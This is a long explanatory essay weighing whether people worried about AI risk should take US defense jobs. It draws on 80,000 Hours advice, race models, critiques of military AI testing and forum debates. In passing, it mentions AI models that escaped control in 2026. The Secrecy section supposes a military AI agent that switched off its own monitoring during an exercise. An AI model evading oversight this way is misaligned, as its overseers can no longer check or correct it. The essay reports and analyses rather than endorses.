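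A policy window also makes it easier for officials to enact whatever they already want. Someone who thinks the PATRIOT Act was a mistake will see it as a reminder that the wrong people may be in those jobs when a window opens.

### The job builds career capital

Even a job that doesn't influence AI can build career capital for one that does. Defense jobs often come with a security clearance, and 80,000 Hours points out that having one makes a person more competitive for other jobs that require clearance.

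80,000 Hours also considers government a good default if AI policy does not work out. From a national-security job, someone could turn to preventing engineered pandemics or a war between great powers. The organization also believes that government posts are easier to get than equally influential ones in industry, because many people prefer industry's pay and freedom.

Career capital reduces AI risk only if the person later uses it for that purpose. People who want promotion in government usually have to spend most of their time on subjects other than AI, and 80,000 Hours accepts that some of what they learn will be of little use elsewhere. An analyst who does classified work cannot show her best reports to a future employer, and her clearance is most useful inside the national-security world, which gives her a reason to stay. Building this kind of career capital therefore makes sense for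 someone who expects to have influence there later, but little sense for someone who plans to leave for a research nonprofit in two years.

### How many people, and how much money?

80,000 Hours supports its case with rough estimates of how many people should enter the federal government and how much money a senior official oversees. Both estimates cover the government as a whole, so a reader interested in defense has to adapt them.

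80,000 Hours expects at least 20 senior offices to deal with advanced AI, so it would like at least 20 senior officials to have a background in the subject. It assumes that a typical entrant has about a 10% chance of reaching a senior role, so it concludes that perhaps 200 people should pursue these careers.

The answer depends heavily on the 10%. At 5% the number of entrants would be 400, and at 20% it would be 100. The closest thing to evidence is a simple model of promotion to the Senior Executive Service, the rank just below political appointees. The model assumes that only federal employees in Washington get promoted, and 80,000 Hours says it implies that they spend an average of 6% of their careers at that rank. Nobody spends a whole career there, so the chance of ever reaching it must be higher than 6%.

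However, the article counts about 7,000 of these posts and 370,000 federal employees in Washington, which works out to just under 2%, not 6%. The 10% could still be about right. For example, if people who reach the rank spend a quarter of their careers there, the average employee's chance of reaching it is about 8%. 80,000 Hours also believes that graduates of top law and policy schools do better than average, but it has not collected data on this.

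A more serious problem is that the 10% is the chance of reaching any senior role, while the 20 officials have to be in offices that deal with AI. If half of the successful entrants end up running shipyards or personnel systems, 400 people would have to enter to produce those 20 officials. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the calculation also leaves out what the entrants would otherwise have done.

80,000 Hours estimated how much money officials oversee by dividing the discretionary budget, which Congress sets each year, by the number of people at each level. It gives this budget as $1.2 trillion in the text but notes in a footnote that it had risen to $1.7 trillion by 2022. Only the larger figure reproduces the published results.

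| Group | People | With $1.2 trillion | With $1.7 trillion | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All federal employees except postal workers | 2.3 million | $520,000 | $740,000 | $700,000 |
| Federal employees in Washington | 370,000 | $3.2 million | $4.6 million | $4.6 million |
| Senior executives and political appointees | 12,000 | $100 million | $142 million | $142 million |
| Political appointees | 4,000 | $300 million | $425 million | $425 million |

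A senior executive or appointee would control an average of $142 million a year if that group controlled the entire budget. 80,000 Hours calls the results "more of an upper bound" because the method counts the same money several times. Each row divides the full $1.7 trillion among one group, but an appointee, an executive and an analyst in the same chain of command cannot all control the same dollar. Superiors limit what each of them can do, and managers hand parts of their budgets to their teams. 80,000 Hours does not know how control is divided, but guesses that the method greatly overstates the influence of junior people and understates that of senior ones.

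The $700,000 in the first row therefore means very little for a junior Pentagon employee. For the Defense Department alone, dividing $800 billion by three million people, the article's figures, gives about $270,000 each. In November 2026 the administration was seeking a record $1.5 trillion for defense, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pentagon's $1.5 Trillion Ask*. If Congress agreed, the average would rise to about $500,000, but the employee would have no more say over how it was spent. Most of the money would go to salaries, fuel, maintenance and weapons that other people had chosen.

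The calculation also leaves out influence that doesn't depend on controlling a budget, which a junior employee might have. A reviewer can get a testing rule tightened without controlling any budget, and 80,000 Hours notes that some of the most important work on AI, such as negotiating an agreement not to race, would cost the government little. The figures are better evidence that a few senior posts matter a great deal than that an entry-level post does.

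### Could governments simply buy AI from contractors?

In 2020, an EA Forum reader questioned the whole case for AI policy careers in government. The reader raised this with Ben Garfinkel, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, who was answering questions after his interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. In the same discussion, *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe within a century at between 0.1% and 1%. He thought this was low by the standards of people in the field but high enough to justify a lot of work.

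The reader gave two reasons why governments might never be leading actors in AI, which would leave people who joined them far from the important decisions. Governments had to become experts in nuclear technology to get nuclear weapons, but they can buy AI weapons from contractors. They also compete economically, and for that purpose supporting domestic AI companies makes more sense than developing AI themselves.

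A government career looks better if AI could make a catastrophic war more or less likely, but the reader was also not convinced that working on AI was the best way to prevent one. The effective altruism community seemed to have adopted the argument as an extra reason to work on AI, without first asking how best to prevent war. Meanwhile, more and more of its members were studying subjects like security studies in Washington.

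Garfinkel replied that he felt "pretty positively" about these careers. Even if private companies did most of the research, he expected governments to become much more active once AI seriously threatened security, for example if safety failures became increasingly damaging. He also expected governments to be heavily involved in any decision that might fix the long-term course of AI. Private actors cannot provide some remedies, such as binding regulation, international agreements and enormous research programs.

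He replies that in most futures where work on AI governance turns out to be valuable, something has gone seriously wrong or is about to, and governments matter in those futures. This argument holds even if governments don't build AI. It is a good argument for government careers in general but a weaker one for defense careers, because a regulator or a diplomat might write the rule or negotiate the agreement.

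Another reply is that if the military buys its AI from contractors, government staff can influence what gets built, provided that the companies want the contract. Staff have to decide what to buy, write the requirements and test what arrives.

In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris 2020), Garfinkel described how AI might make war more likely. It could help one side find the other's nuclear weapons, including those on submarines, and so tempt that side to strike first. Autonomous weapons could also start a clash by accident and escalate it before any human understood what was happening. But he was unsure whether AI was more destabilizing than hypersonic missiles, and he thought that relations with China, or who wins an election, might matter more than either. He still suggested that people worried about a great-power war consider a career in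 US foreign policy or national-security institutions.

He distinguishes between working in national security and specializing in AI there, since someone can have a good reason to do the first without having one to do the second.

Events since then support both sides about who builds AI. The reader was right that governments would rely on companies. 80,000 Hours recounts that in 2025 President Trump rolled back broad controls on chip exports and shifted the focus to enabling American AI development, close to what the reader had predicted. The Pentagon is now spending heavily to adopt commercial technology. When AI models escaped control in 2026, the White House turned to the companies for safety measures.

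Garfinkel was right that governments would not stay passive. The talks Tucker reported are the kind of response to safety failures that Garfinkel had described. But the response was patchy, and lawmakers attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". Some of the activity also had little to do with safety. In January, the secretary of defense ordered an AI-first military to win a race, which creates more AI jobs in defense but doesn't necessarily make them good places to reduce risk.

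AI has become part of the rivalry between the United States and China. Julian Gewirtz, a former National Security Council official, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had done more than any other event in the past year or so to shape Beijing's thinking about AI risk, by sharpening its old concern about American cyber capabilities. Although a company's product caused that change, officials have to manage the consequences. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security advisor, argued in an interview republished by 80,000 Hours that the two countries should compete hard while keeping enough guardrails to prevent conflict.

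Whether AI will undermine nuclear deterrence is still unsettled. Deterrence requires that a country can strike back after a nuclear attack, and some theorists think advanced AI could remove that ability by locating all of an enemy's weapons at once, disabling the systems that command them, or greatly improving missile defense. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani examined this idea in a 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. According to the episode's title, AI probably won't end mutual deterrence.

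These developments show that AI matters to war, but they don't show that working on AI is the best way to prevent one. Someone whose main fear is a war over Taiwan could reasonably choose a China policy job without "AI" in its title over a job at the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO).

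## How could such a job increase the risk?

The organizations that recommend these jobs also warn about them. 80,000 Hours believes AI policy jobs in the US government carry a higher risk of accidental harm than most other work on AI governance. It lists the Defense Department as a relevant employer but says that the potential for harm there is significant and that it hasn't recommended many of the department's roles. One reason for caution is that reversing a government policy is much harder than correcting a misguided think tank report.

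### Putting unreliable systems into service

Someone can do harm in a defense job by being good at it. Suppose a Pentagon office wants to use a language model to translate intercepted phone calls, but nobody on the staff can get one running on the classified network. A capable newcomer solves the problem in a month. Officers then start using the translations to choose targets before anyone has measured how often the model misunderstands the local dialect.

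Something similar seems to have happened in Gaza. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) reports that the Israeli military used AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications when identifying targets, although such models were known to be inaccurate in Arabic. To predict how many civilians an attack might affect, an algorithm counted phones connected to nearby cell towers, without accounting for phones that were switched off or children who had none. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, and rely here on press investigations by the Associated Press, the Washington Post and others.

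They also warn that errors compound when one AI system feeds another. Suppose a system transcribes 95% of calls correctly, translates 90% of the transcripts correctly and draws the right conclusion from 90% of the translations. If the errors are independent, it gets all three steps right for only about 77% of calls.

The best reply is that armed forces will adopt AI anyway, and a careful engineer might notice that nobody has tested the dialect. This argument works well for people with the power to hold a system back. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, calls current AI "fundamentally brittle" and unsuited to very high-stakes uses. If that is right, honest testers should often reject targeting systems. But if a commander can field the system regardless, the tester may do little more than complete its paperwork.

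### Did AI safety ideas lower the old standards?

Khlaaf and Myers West also argue more broadly that AI companies and organizations focused on AI safety have weakened the standards for judging dangerous military systems, by changing what safety terms mean and by invoking a race with China. They call this "safety revisionism".

Their model for setting standards comes from nuclear engineering. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of formal risk analysis who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial reactors, thought that engineers in a democracy should estimate how likely a system is to kill people, and that society should decide how much of that risk to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about one death per 10,000 people per year, similar to the everyday risks people normally accept.

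Engineers can turn a limit like that into a requirement for a particular system. Khlaaf and Myers West give the example of Safety Integrity Levels, a scale for how rarely a safety system must fail when someone needs it:

| Level | Permitted chance of failure when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% |

The stricter levels require a lot of evidence. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 100 uses, a tester needs about 300 realistic trials in a row without a failure. For less than one failure in 10,000 uses, the tester needs about 30,000.

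Khlaaf and Myers West think that AI companies use the vocabulary of safety engineering without its discipline. In that field, a *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. They object that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses safety cases to help set targets, when a safety case should show that a system meets a target already set. They also object to claims that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", because such claims include no number that a tester could check.

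They make the same criticism of *red-teaming*, in which people try to provoke an AI model into harmful behavior, and of general benchmarks. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design for particular conditions, never vehicles in general. By the same logic, a model's score on puzzles is poor evidence that it can identify military targets.

Their main American example is Task Force Lima, which the Defense Department created to work out how to evaluate large AI models for defense. They write that it evaluated general capabilities instead of building on established military safety practice, and that it ended with a new office for "rapid user-centric experimentation". The Navy's chief information officer had advised against operational use of commercial models. In the AI Now Institute's summary, Khlaaf argues that the push for military AI has put life-or-death decisions "in the hands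 of those with little public accountability".

This is good evidence that AI companies use old terms loosely and that the Pentagon chose quick experiments. It is weaker evidence that the first caused the second, because Khlaaf and Myers West do not trace a particular Pentagon decision to an argument from the AI safety community. They quote Vice President JD Vance, who said in 2025 that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", and they blame talk of alignment for making "safety" sound unrelated to reliable machinery. But Vance may simply have wanted speed. AI models have improved greatly since 2025, which weakens the paper's doubts about what they can do but not its point that each military use needs its own test.

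Someone who favors engagement could accept most of this and still recommend some defense jobs. Khlaaf and Myers West want the military to keep its established testing standards, and the military needs testers who understand AI to apply them. Khlaaf and Myers West also accept that evaluations of capabilities can be constructive when evaluators think systematically about safety, and that agreeing on acceptable risks may take years or decades. Systems will enter service in the meantime, so a supporter of engagement would say a test that catches some failures is better than none.

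Khlaaf and Myers West would probably answer that a weak test can be worse than none, because it can mislead the officials responsible into approving a system with only "a veneer of safety". The disagreement therefore depends on what those officials would have done without the test. Even a partial test helps if they would have fielded the system anyway, but if they were hesitating, it might give them an excuse to approve it. Someone who moves from AI safety to a Pentagon testing office could reduce the danger by learning the military's own safety standards before introducing methods from AI companies.

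### Feeding a race

80,000 Hours warns that rivals in a race might cut safety research, and it cites a formal model of that risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from the Future of Humanity Institute, describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*. It chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

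A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*). If *μ*/(*e* × *n*) is more than 1, every team takes full precautions.

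The table applies their formulas with *μ* = 1. At that value, dropping all its precautions gives a team an advantage as large as the most capable possible team has over the least capable.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
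| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Hostility makes the race more dangerous, and more competitors usually do too. Surprisingly, information also makes it more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by *e*, the level of enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (*e* = 1), it takes only a fifth of the possible precautions.

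The model treats each team as a single decision-maker, so it is harder to say what it means for one employee, but a job can still change some of the model's quantities. A diplomat who makes two governments less hostile reduces *e*, which always lowers the risk in the model. An engineer who raises her own side's capability lowers the risk if her side is ahead, because a bigger lead lets it be more careful. If her side is behind, her work raises the risk, because the leader cuts precautions as its lead shrinks.

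Some people argue for a larger American lead on these grounds. But capabilities in the model are fixed at the start, so it does not account for China possibly spending more in response to a bigger lead.

According to the model, an intelligence analyst who accurately reports a rival's progress might increase the danger. However, two governments that agree to limit AI development need some way to check on each other, and the model does not include such agreements. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements require.

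The equations give a more encouraging result for someone who argues for slightly more caution. Take two teams with full enmity, each at a safety level of 0.50. If one raises its level to 0.55 and the other does nothing, the chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 48%, while the careful team's expected payoff falls only from 0.250 to 0.248. The other team's best response is then to raise its own level to about 0.53. One team's added caution can therefore make the other more careful, so an official who wins a small concession on testing may reduce the risk by more than the concession alone would.

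The model also covers only the race to build the first powerful AI. A Pentagon office that installs a commercial chatbot isn't in that race and affects it mainly through the money it spends and the alarm it causes abroad.

Later work suggests that fear of falling behind can lead people to take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a repeated game in which they could develop a technology safely or unsafely. Their behavior was best explained by their early choices, their reactions to the opponent and their fear of falling behind. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, neither the level of risk nor the players' appetite for it had a significant effect. Players in a simple game are not defense officials, but the result suggests that an analyst could do real damage by exaggerating a rival's progress, and some good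 by correcting such exaggerations.

Convincing officials that AI is dangerous also might not make them slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" of conditions in which rivals deploy early, even though they expect to lose on average by doing so, because waiting could mean losing everything to the other side. In that model, the region grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse. By contrast, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of two AI firms, finds that greater danger favors slowing down. At intermediate levels of danger, though, the firms could end up either racing or holding back, and even very fast safety research doesn't rule out a race.

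*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites researchers who consider the AI race a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers that both hold back, but races if it expects the other to. If these researchers are right, defense staff who can verify a rival's restraint would be valuable, but staff whose job is to win the race would make it harder for the other side to hold back.

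Critics of the Pentagon's current strategy make a similar point about policy. The Kroc Institute, a peace research center at the University of Notre Dame, argues that a winner-takes-all approach could increase the risk of AI-related conflicts and that diplomacy now may help put safeguards in place. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that analogies with nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy. Khlaaf and Myers West also consider the nuclear comparison misleading, because AI supports other systems and is not itself a weapon, but they want AI to follow the nuclear industry's way of setting acceptable risks.

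The best argument for taking a defense job is that the race will continue whoever staffs the Pentagon, and people inside can keep it from becoming more reckless. They don't have to accept that caution means losing. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that even the next round of safety rules, such as outside audits and chip location checks, would probably add little to the burden on American companies. The argument for taking these jobs applies much better to officials who work on testing or verification than to those who work on speeding up procurement.

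### Making a dangerous use look acceptable

An employee can cause harm by lending a project legitimacy, whatever she builds. Suppose senators ask a general about software that suggests targets. He tells them that a respected AI safety researcher reviewed it, but not that she objected and her superiors overruled her, and the senators move on to the next subject.

*Apply to be a Safety Engineer at Lockheed Martin!*, an April Fools' Day post on the EA Forum, mocks safety jobs at companies that help write the rules they must follow. The imaginary recruit would help the weapons maker pass the "checks and balances we've helped Federal Governments develop". Readers would have recognized the resemblance to advertisements for safety jobs at AI companies, some of which also do this.

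A commenter on *Apply to be a Safety Engineer at Lockheed Martin* called Lockheed a poor choice for this parody, because almost any job at a cigarette company helps to sell more cigarettes, while the social effects of jobs at Lockheed vary enormously. Submarines that are hard to find reduce the pressure to strike first in a nuclear crisis, and spy satellites helped the superpowers check each other's compliance with arms-control agreements. But hypersonic missiles and killer drones probably encourage an arms race. The commenter wanted 80,000 Hours to give more detailed advice about such jobs, since most discussion came down to whether the military was good or bad.

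The harm from lending legitimacy should also depend on how well known the employee is. Few people outside the Pentagon know who reviews its testing rules, so a junior civil servant in that job lends the Pentagon almost no credibility. A famous researcher on an advisory board lends it much more and may have less influence on the details.

People can withdraw some of this credibility by leaving publicly. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes how he fought the company's Pentagon deal from the inside, failed and left. Google signed a deal allowing "any lawful purpose" but not the development of lethal autonomous weapons, according to Common Dreams, while hundreds of its workers asked the chief executive to keep its models out of covert work. Turner's case also shows how little influence an employee may have once senior managers want a contract.

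### False reassurance

80,000 Hours also warns its readers against giving the impression that someone is managing the risks when nobody is, or that the risks are lower than they are. Lending legitimacy to a use makes people accept what they would otherwise question, whereas false reassurance gives them a mistaken belief about the facts. Even a well-meaning official can therefore cause false reassurance by publishing an accurate but incomplete statement.

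A 2026 executive order told federal agencies to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for deciding which AI models count as especially advanced. Companies can then choose to give the government up to 30 days of confidential access before they share a model with other trusted partners, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026). If an agency announced that it had reviewed a model under this program, the public might take that as approval, even though it can't see the tests and the agency may have had no power to stop the release.

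Insiders are also best placed to prevent this. An official who drafts the announcement can state what the agency tested, what it didn't test and whether the company changed anything as a result. This works only if the press office keeps the last two points.

### Tying AI safety to one political camp

AI safety could lose support if the public starts to see it as one party's project. 80,000 Hours fears that opponents would then find AI safety easier to dismiss. If safety advocates join the Pentagon as one president's appointees, the next administration may not welcome their ideas.

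Hostile commentators already treat AI safety as one faction's agenda. The Dossier's *The Pentagon, Anthropic, and The Battle For AI Control* accuses effective altruists of believing that they should set the rules for how governments use AI. However, it targets Anthropic, a company in a dispute with the Pentagon, rather than government employees. People in AI safety can therefore become political targets by refusing military work as well as by accepting it.

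Career civil servants face less of this risk because they serve under both parties. The AI safety community could also protect itself by encouraging people to work for both Republicans and Democrats, and by not describing a testing rule as a victory for its own movement.

### Secrecy

Someone with a security clearance may learn about a danger and be unable to tell the public. For example, an analyst might read a classified report about a military AI agent that switched off its own monitoring during an exercise. She can tell her superiors, an inspector general or, by certain routes, the congressional intelligence committees. If they do nothing, she still cannot publish the report without risking prosecution. A university researcher would be free to warn the public but would probably never have heard about the exercise.

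*Some Comments on Recent AI Safety Developments* (2024) compares this arrangement to the one-way mirror in an interrogation room. National-security agencies can use any advance that companies and universities make public, but outsiders can't see what the agencies do with it. The post draws on the history of cryptography, in which the National Security Agency kept its advances secret while civilian research continued.

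The post predicts that agencies will use public alignment research for other purposes. Common training methods reward some responses and discourage others, whatever values the trainer has in mind. A military could use the same methods to build what the post calls an "anti-aligned" model, one that is good at developing cyberweapons or writing propaganda. Every improvement in the methods would help both alignment research and the development of such models. The post cites agreements between AI companies and the military as signs of this trend, but it has no direct evidence that anyone has built such a model and acknowledges that outsiders would never know without leaks.

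Khlaaf and Myers West see a related problem for testing. AI companies keep their models secret for commercial reasons, and the military classifies how it uses them, so independent experts may be unable to examine either.

Secrecy is also a reason to take a cleared job. If only people with clearances know what the most dangerous systems can do, the AI safety community may want some of its members to have clearances. The 2024 post acknowledges that advocates inside the military might resist harmful projects because they understand the risks. But outsiders, including the advisers who might recommend the same path to others, can't tell whether those advocates are succeeding.

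### People who advise staying out

Advocates of a pause object to the goal of much of this work, which is to help the United States win the AI race. According to its answers quoted by Astral Codex Ten, the campaign group PauseAI mainly wants an international pause in AI development, enforced by a treaty that China would also sign. In this view, such jobs work against that treaty. An EA Forum post, *Please Don't Win the AI Race*, argues that America is already preparing to protect its lead with much greater secrecy and an AI-powered military, and that the Chinese government is aware of the power at stake.

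Some opponents of the AI race go further and doubt that anyone can reliably control a superintelligent AI. If they are right, safety staff at an organization racing to build one can't make it safe and only give everyone else a false sense of security. These critics mostly have AI companies in mind, but the argument applies just as well to a defense department that builds or pays for the same technology.

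Antimilitarist effective altruists have a different objection, which would hold even if AI were perfectly reliable. They point out that the United States has fought nearly all its wars since 1945 in poorer countries, not against great powers. An engineer who hopes to deter China might therefore be more likely to help kill the kind of people effective altruists' favorite charities try to save. They also worry that someone who joins to make weapons more precise may find that nobody else in the office sees the work that way, and gradually come to share their colleagues' view.

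80,000 Hours once had a similar view of weapons research, ranking it sixth on its 2015 list of the most harmful jobs. It wrote that "in general we expect this work to be very bad for the world", a passage quoted by a participant in the EA Forum discussion *OpenAI from Non-profit to deal with the U.S. Department of War*, opened by Nick (2026). 80,000 Hours reasoned that new weapons spread until both sides have them, which usually makes the remaining wars more destructive, and that researchers might stumble on new means of mass destruction. This argument against designing weapons doesn't obviously apply to someone who tests them or negotiates limits on them.

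Nick wanted 80,000 Hours to remove all OpenAI jobs from its job board after the company agreed to put its models on a classified military network. Another participant replied that OpenAI might build a superintelligent AI, so it was important for the company to have a good safety team, however bad its other decisions were. The argument for having safety-minded staff at the Pentagon is similar.

Alex Parry, who also took part, doubted that most machine learning engineers were suited to such a role. He thought it required proven moral resilience in hostile organizations and enough social skill to build a network of colleagues who would speak up at the right moment. He admitted that he was generalizing about engineers, but readers can still consider honestly whether they have these qualities before applying.

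Most of these critics would still need some people in government, because a treaty to pause AI requires negotiators, and enforcing it requires experts who can tell whether the other side is cheating. A pause advocate can oppose a job in weapons procurement and support one in verification without contradiction.

### "Someone else would do it"

People considering a troubling job often tell themselves that someone else will take it if they don't. That argument has some force for the work itself, since refusing the job barely delays the system if the Pentagon would hire an equally good engineer the same week.

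An engineer who accepts the job speeds up the system's development more when the post is hard to fill. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the office would immediately find an equally good engineer and a 20% chance that the post would stay empty for a year. By accepting, the engineer brings the system forward by 2.4 months on average. Technical posts in government may well stay empty, given the low pay and slow hiring. Anyone who says that the government desperately lacks AI experts can't also assume that it would quickly find an equally good one.

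Replacement can also undermine the case for taking a beneficial job. The commenter on the Lockheed parody imagined taking a job on submarine stealth, which makes nuclear war less likely, and thereby freeing another engineer to work on submarine detection, which makes it more likely. If engineers move between posts like this, it hardly matters which one a newcomer takes, and her effect is closer to that of adding an engineer to the whole company.

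The argument that someone else would take the job anyway fails when the harm comes from making the system seem more legitimate. The department could use a well-known safety researcher's reputation to defend the system, but an ordinary applicant would bring no such reputation, so all of this harm would be due to the researcher. The argument also doesn't help people who think it is wrong to take part in killing, because they care about what they do themselves as well as the outcome.

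The argument that someone else would take the job anyway is weaker where safety-minded candidates are rare. The next candidate for a testing job might never think to ask whether an updated model needs retesting, so a careful applicant would make a difference by taking it. That rarity is also a reason for caution about jobs that speed up adoption, because an AI safety specialist may be unusually good at persuading a nervous commander that the system is ready.

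## How do advisers tell a useful defense job from a harmful one?

Advisers mostly judge the job rather than the employer. The Pentagon pays some people to test AI systems and others to rush the same systems into service. 80,000 Hours tells readers to look at what a particular job involves before condemning or excusing a whole industry. Its criteria appear in several articles, most about other kinds of work, so a reader considering a defense job has to figure out how to apply them.

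### Doing harm for the greater good

80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* gives the most general advice. By default, it recommends against taking a job that directly causes significant harm, even if the person expects to do more good overall.

The article compares taking a harmful job for the greater good with killing one person to give the organs to five others. Almost everyone thinks that killing is wrong. Most philosophers who judge actions only by their results agree in practice, because such killings would have indirect effects that left everyone worse off. 80,000 Hours thinks harmful jobs do indirect harm too. Someone who takes one may damage the reputation of any movement she belongs to, absorb her colleagues' norms, and make the job look acceptable to people who have no plan to do good with it. She has probably also overestimated the benefits, since people often judge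 an option too generously when it looks exceptionally good to them. And a similar job without the harm is often available.

For the remaining cases, 80,000 Hours suggests that a job-seeker first compare the benefits with the harms, including hidden ones, and turn the job down if the harms are larger. If she is highly confident that the benefits are about 100 times as large as the harms, the job is probably permissible. People who care mainly about consequences might accept 10 times, and people who give more weight to moral rules might want 1,000. If the benefits are smaller than that, she should ask whether she would be harming people as a means to her goal, whether they consent, and whether the arrangement is exploitative or unjust. When the harm is only a side effect, benefits two to five times as large may be enough.

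An engineer might build targeting software in the hope of becoming senior enough to restrain its use. The software is meant to help kill people who have not consented, so she would need something close to the 100-fold margin. A tester who approves the software after careful trials shares some responsibility if it later fails. But the failure would be a side effect of work meant to prevent it, so a much smaller margin might be enough.

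80,000 Hours lists weapons development among jobs that probably do too much harm, along with factory farming and lobbying for industries that depend on special favors, though it cautions that it did not research the list thoroughly. It makes an allowance for national security, where it thinks nobody can guarantee they will never do serious harm but some people can prevent a great deal of it. In its view, enough progress on AI risk could outweigh the harms, particularly for someone with no better option. It also notes that governments have sometimes done substantial harm in the name of national security, and that staff have a duty to protect one country, possibly at another's expense.

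The allowance would be easy to abuse if it didn't require high confidence. If AI might kill everyone, even a one-in-a-million chance of preventing that seems to outweigh almost any harm one engineer could do, so the test would permit every job in the Pentagon. The confidence requirement rules this out because someone with a one-in-a-million chance of doing enormous good cannot be confident of doing any. 80,000 Hours also notes that its ratios assume people know the size of the harms and benefits, and that uncertainty about them calls for much more caution.

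*Legality as a Career Harm Assessment Heuristic* proposes a simpler test: whether the work is legal. A commenter thought 80,000 Hours was more restrictive. The legal test does little to separate useful defense jobs from harmful ones, since designing a missile for the US government is legal.

### Three rules for avoiding accidental harm

The test above works only for people who can roughly foresee the harm they might do, and new officials often can't. 80,000 Hours therefore gives people entering government three rules:

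1. Ideally, drop any course of action that might have a large negative impact.
2. Develop expertise, get trained, build a network and draw on what the field has already learned.
3. Match your projects to your abilities and your influence.

Applied strictly, the rule about dropping risky options would exclude much of the Pentagon's work on AI, though the word "ideally" allows many exceptions. The rule is more useful for choosing tasks within a job than for choosing the job itself. For example, someone who works on software for ordering spare parts has little reason to volunteer to connect it to a targeting system, even if the chance of disaster looks small.

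People drafting rules for AI agents could draw on the field's experience by first talking to the officials who wrote the existing rules on autonomous weapons. Those officials would know which proposals the armed services had already rejected, and why.

The rule about ability also helps with choosing a job. A recent graduate might be offered a job as the only person who approves language models for a military command. She couldn't yet tell a good test from a bad one, and nobody would be there to correct her. A junior job on an experienced testing team would probably be safer, though it sounds less important.

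### What advisers endorsed at AI companies

80,000 Hours had already faced a similar problem in 2023, when it reviewed jobs at the companies that build the most advanced AI. Its overall recommendation was "it's complicated". It thought the same employer could offer some of the most useful jobs in the world and some that readers should avoid.

It favored safety research, work on internal policy and government relations, and information security, which protects models from theft and misuse. It told readers to avoid some jobs unless they felt very good about the company's effect on the world. These included making the training of very large models more efficient, and probably marketing, commercialization and fundraising, which tend to feed hype and speed up development.

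At the Defense Department, testing, policy and security jobs most closely resemble the AI company jobs that 80,000 Hours favored, while jobs that spread AI through the armed forces resemble commercialization. However, 80,000 Hours was unsure where to draw the line at AI companies. It had asked 22 well-informed people whether someone worried about catastrophe should accept work that also advances AI capabilities, and the 11 who replied disagreed with one another.

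A commenter on the review compared working at an AI company with joining the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, after a physicist had calculated a 10% chance that the test would ignite the atmosphere. Someone defending the review conceded that working on the Manhattan Project was probably harmful in expectation, but argued that AI companies were different because it was unclear whether AI progress was good or bad overall, and because a careful company in the lead might greatly reduce the danger.

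The argument for helping a careful developer lead in building AI is hard to apply to the Pentagon, which mostly buys its AI and would not become that leader. The case for a Pentagon job has to rest on what the jobholder can change about how the department buys, tests and uses AI.

Advisers are most confident about security jobs. 80,000 Hours' *AI security* (2026) rates that career "Recommended" after an in-depth investigation, whereas its reviews of AI companies and US government jobs rested on medium-depth ones. But a security title does not guarantee that a defense job belongs in this category. CDAO's *Program Manager, Generative AI Cybersecurity* (2026) advertised a job in an office whose mission is to accelerate the adoption of AI. The person hired might stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing data through a chatbot, but might also remove the last security objection to using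 that chatbot for operations it can't handle.

### The dispute over the job board

Many readers see these judgments only as listings on the 80,000 Hours job board. 80,000 Hours says it endorses the roles it lists, not the organizations offering them. When its staff don't know an employer well or are unsure about a role, they investigate further and sometimes consult outside experts. They acknowledge they have limited time and expertise for this.

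The board also includes jobs that mainly build skills. Barnes, who runs it, has said that it selects roles for people who expect AI to transform the world in the coming years, including roles that build career capital. A listing can therefore mean that the job reduces risk directly or that it is good preparation for one that does. This difference matters a great deal for defense jobs, because a reader might take a job that speeds up deployment, believing that an adviser had judged the work itself beneficial.

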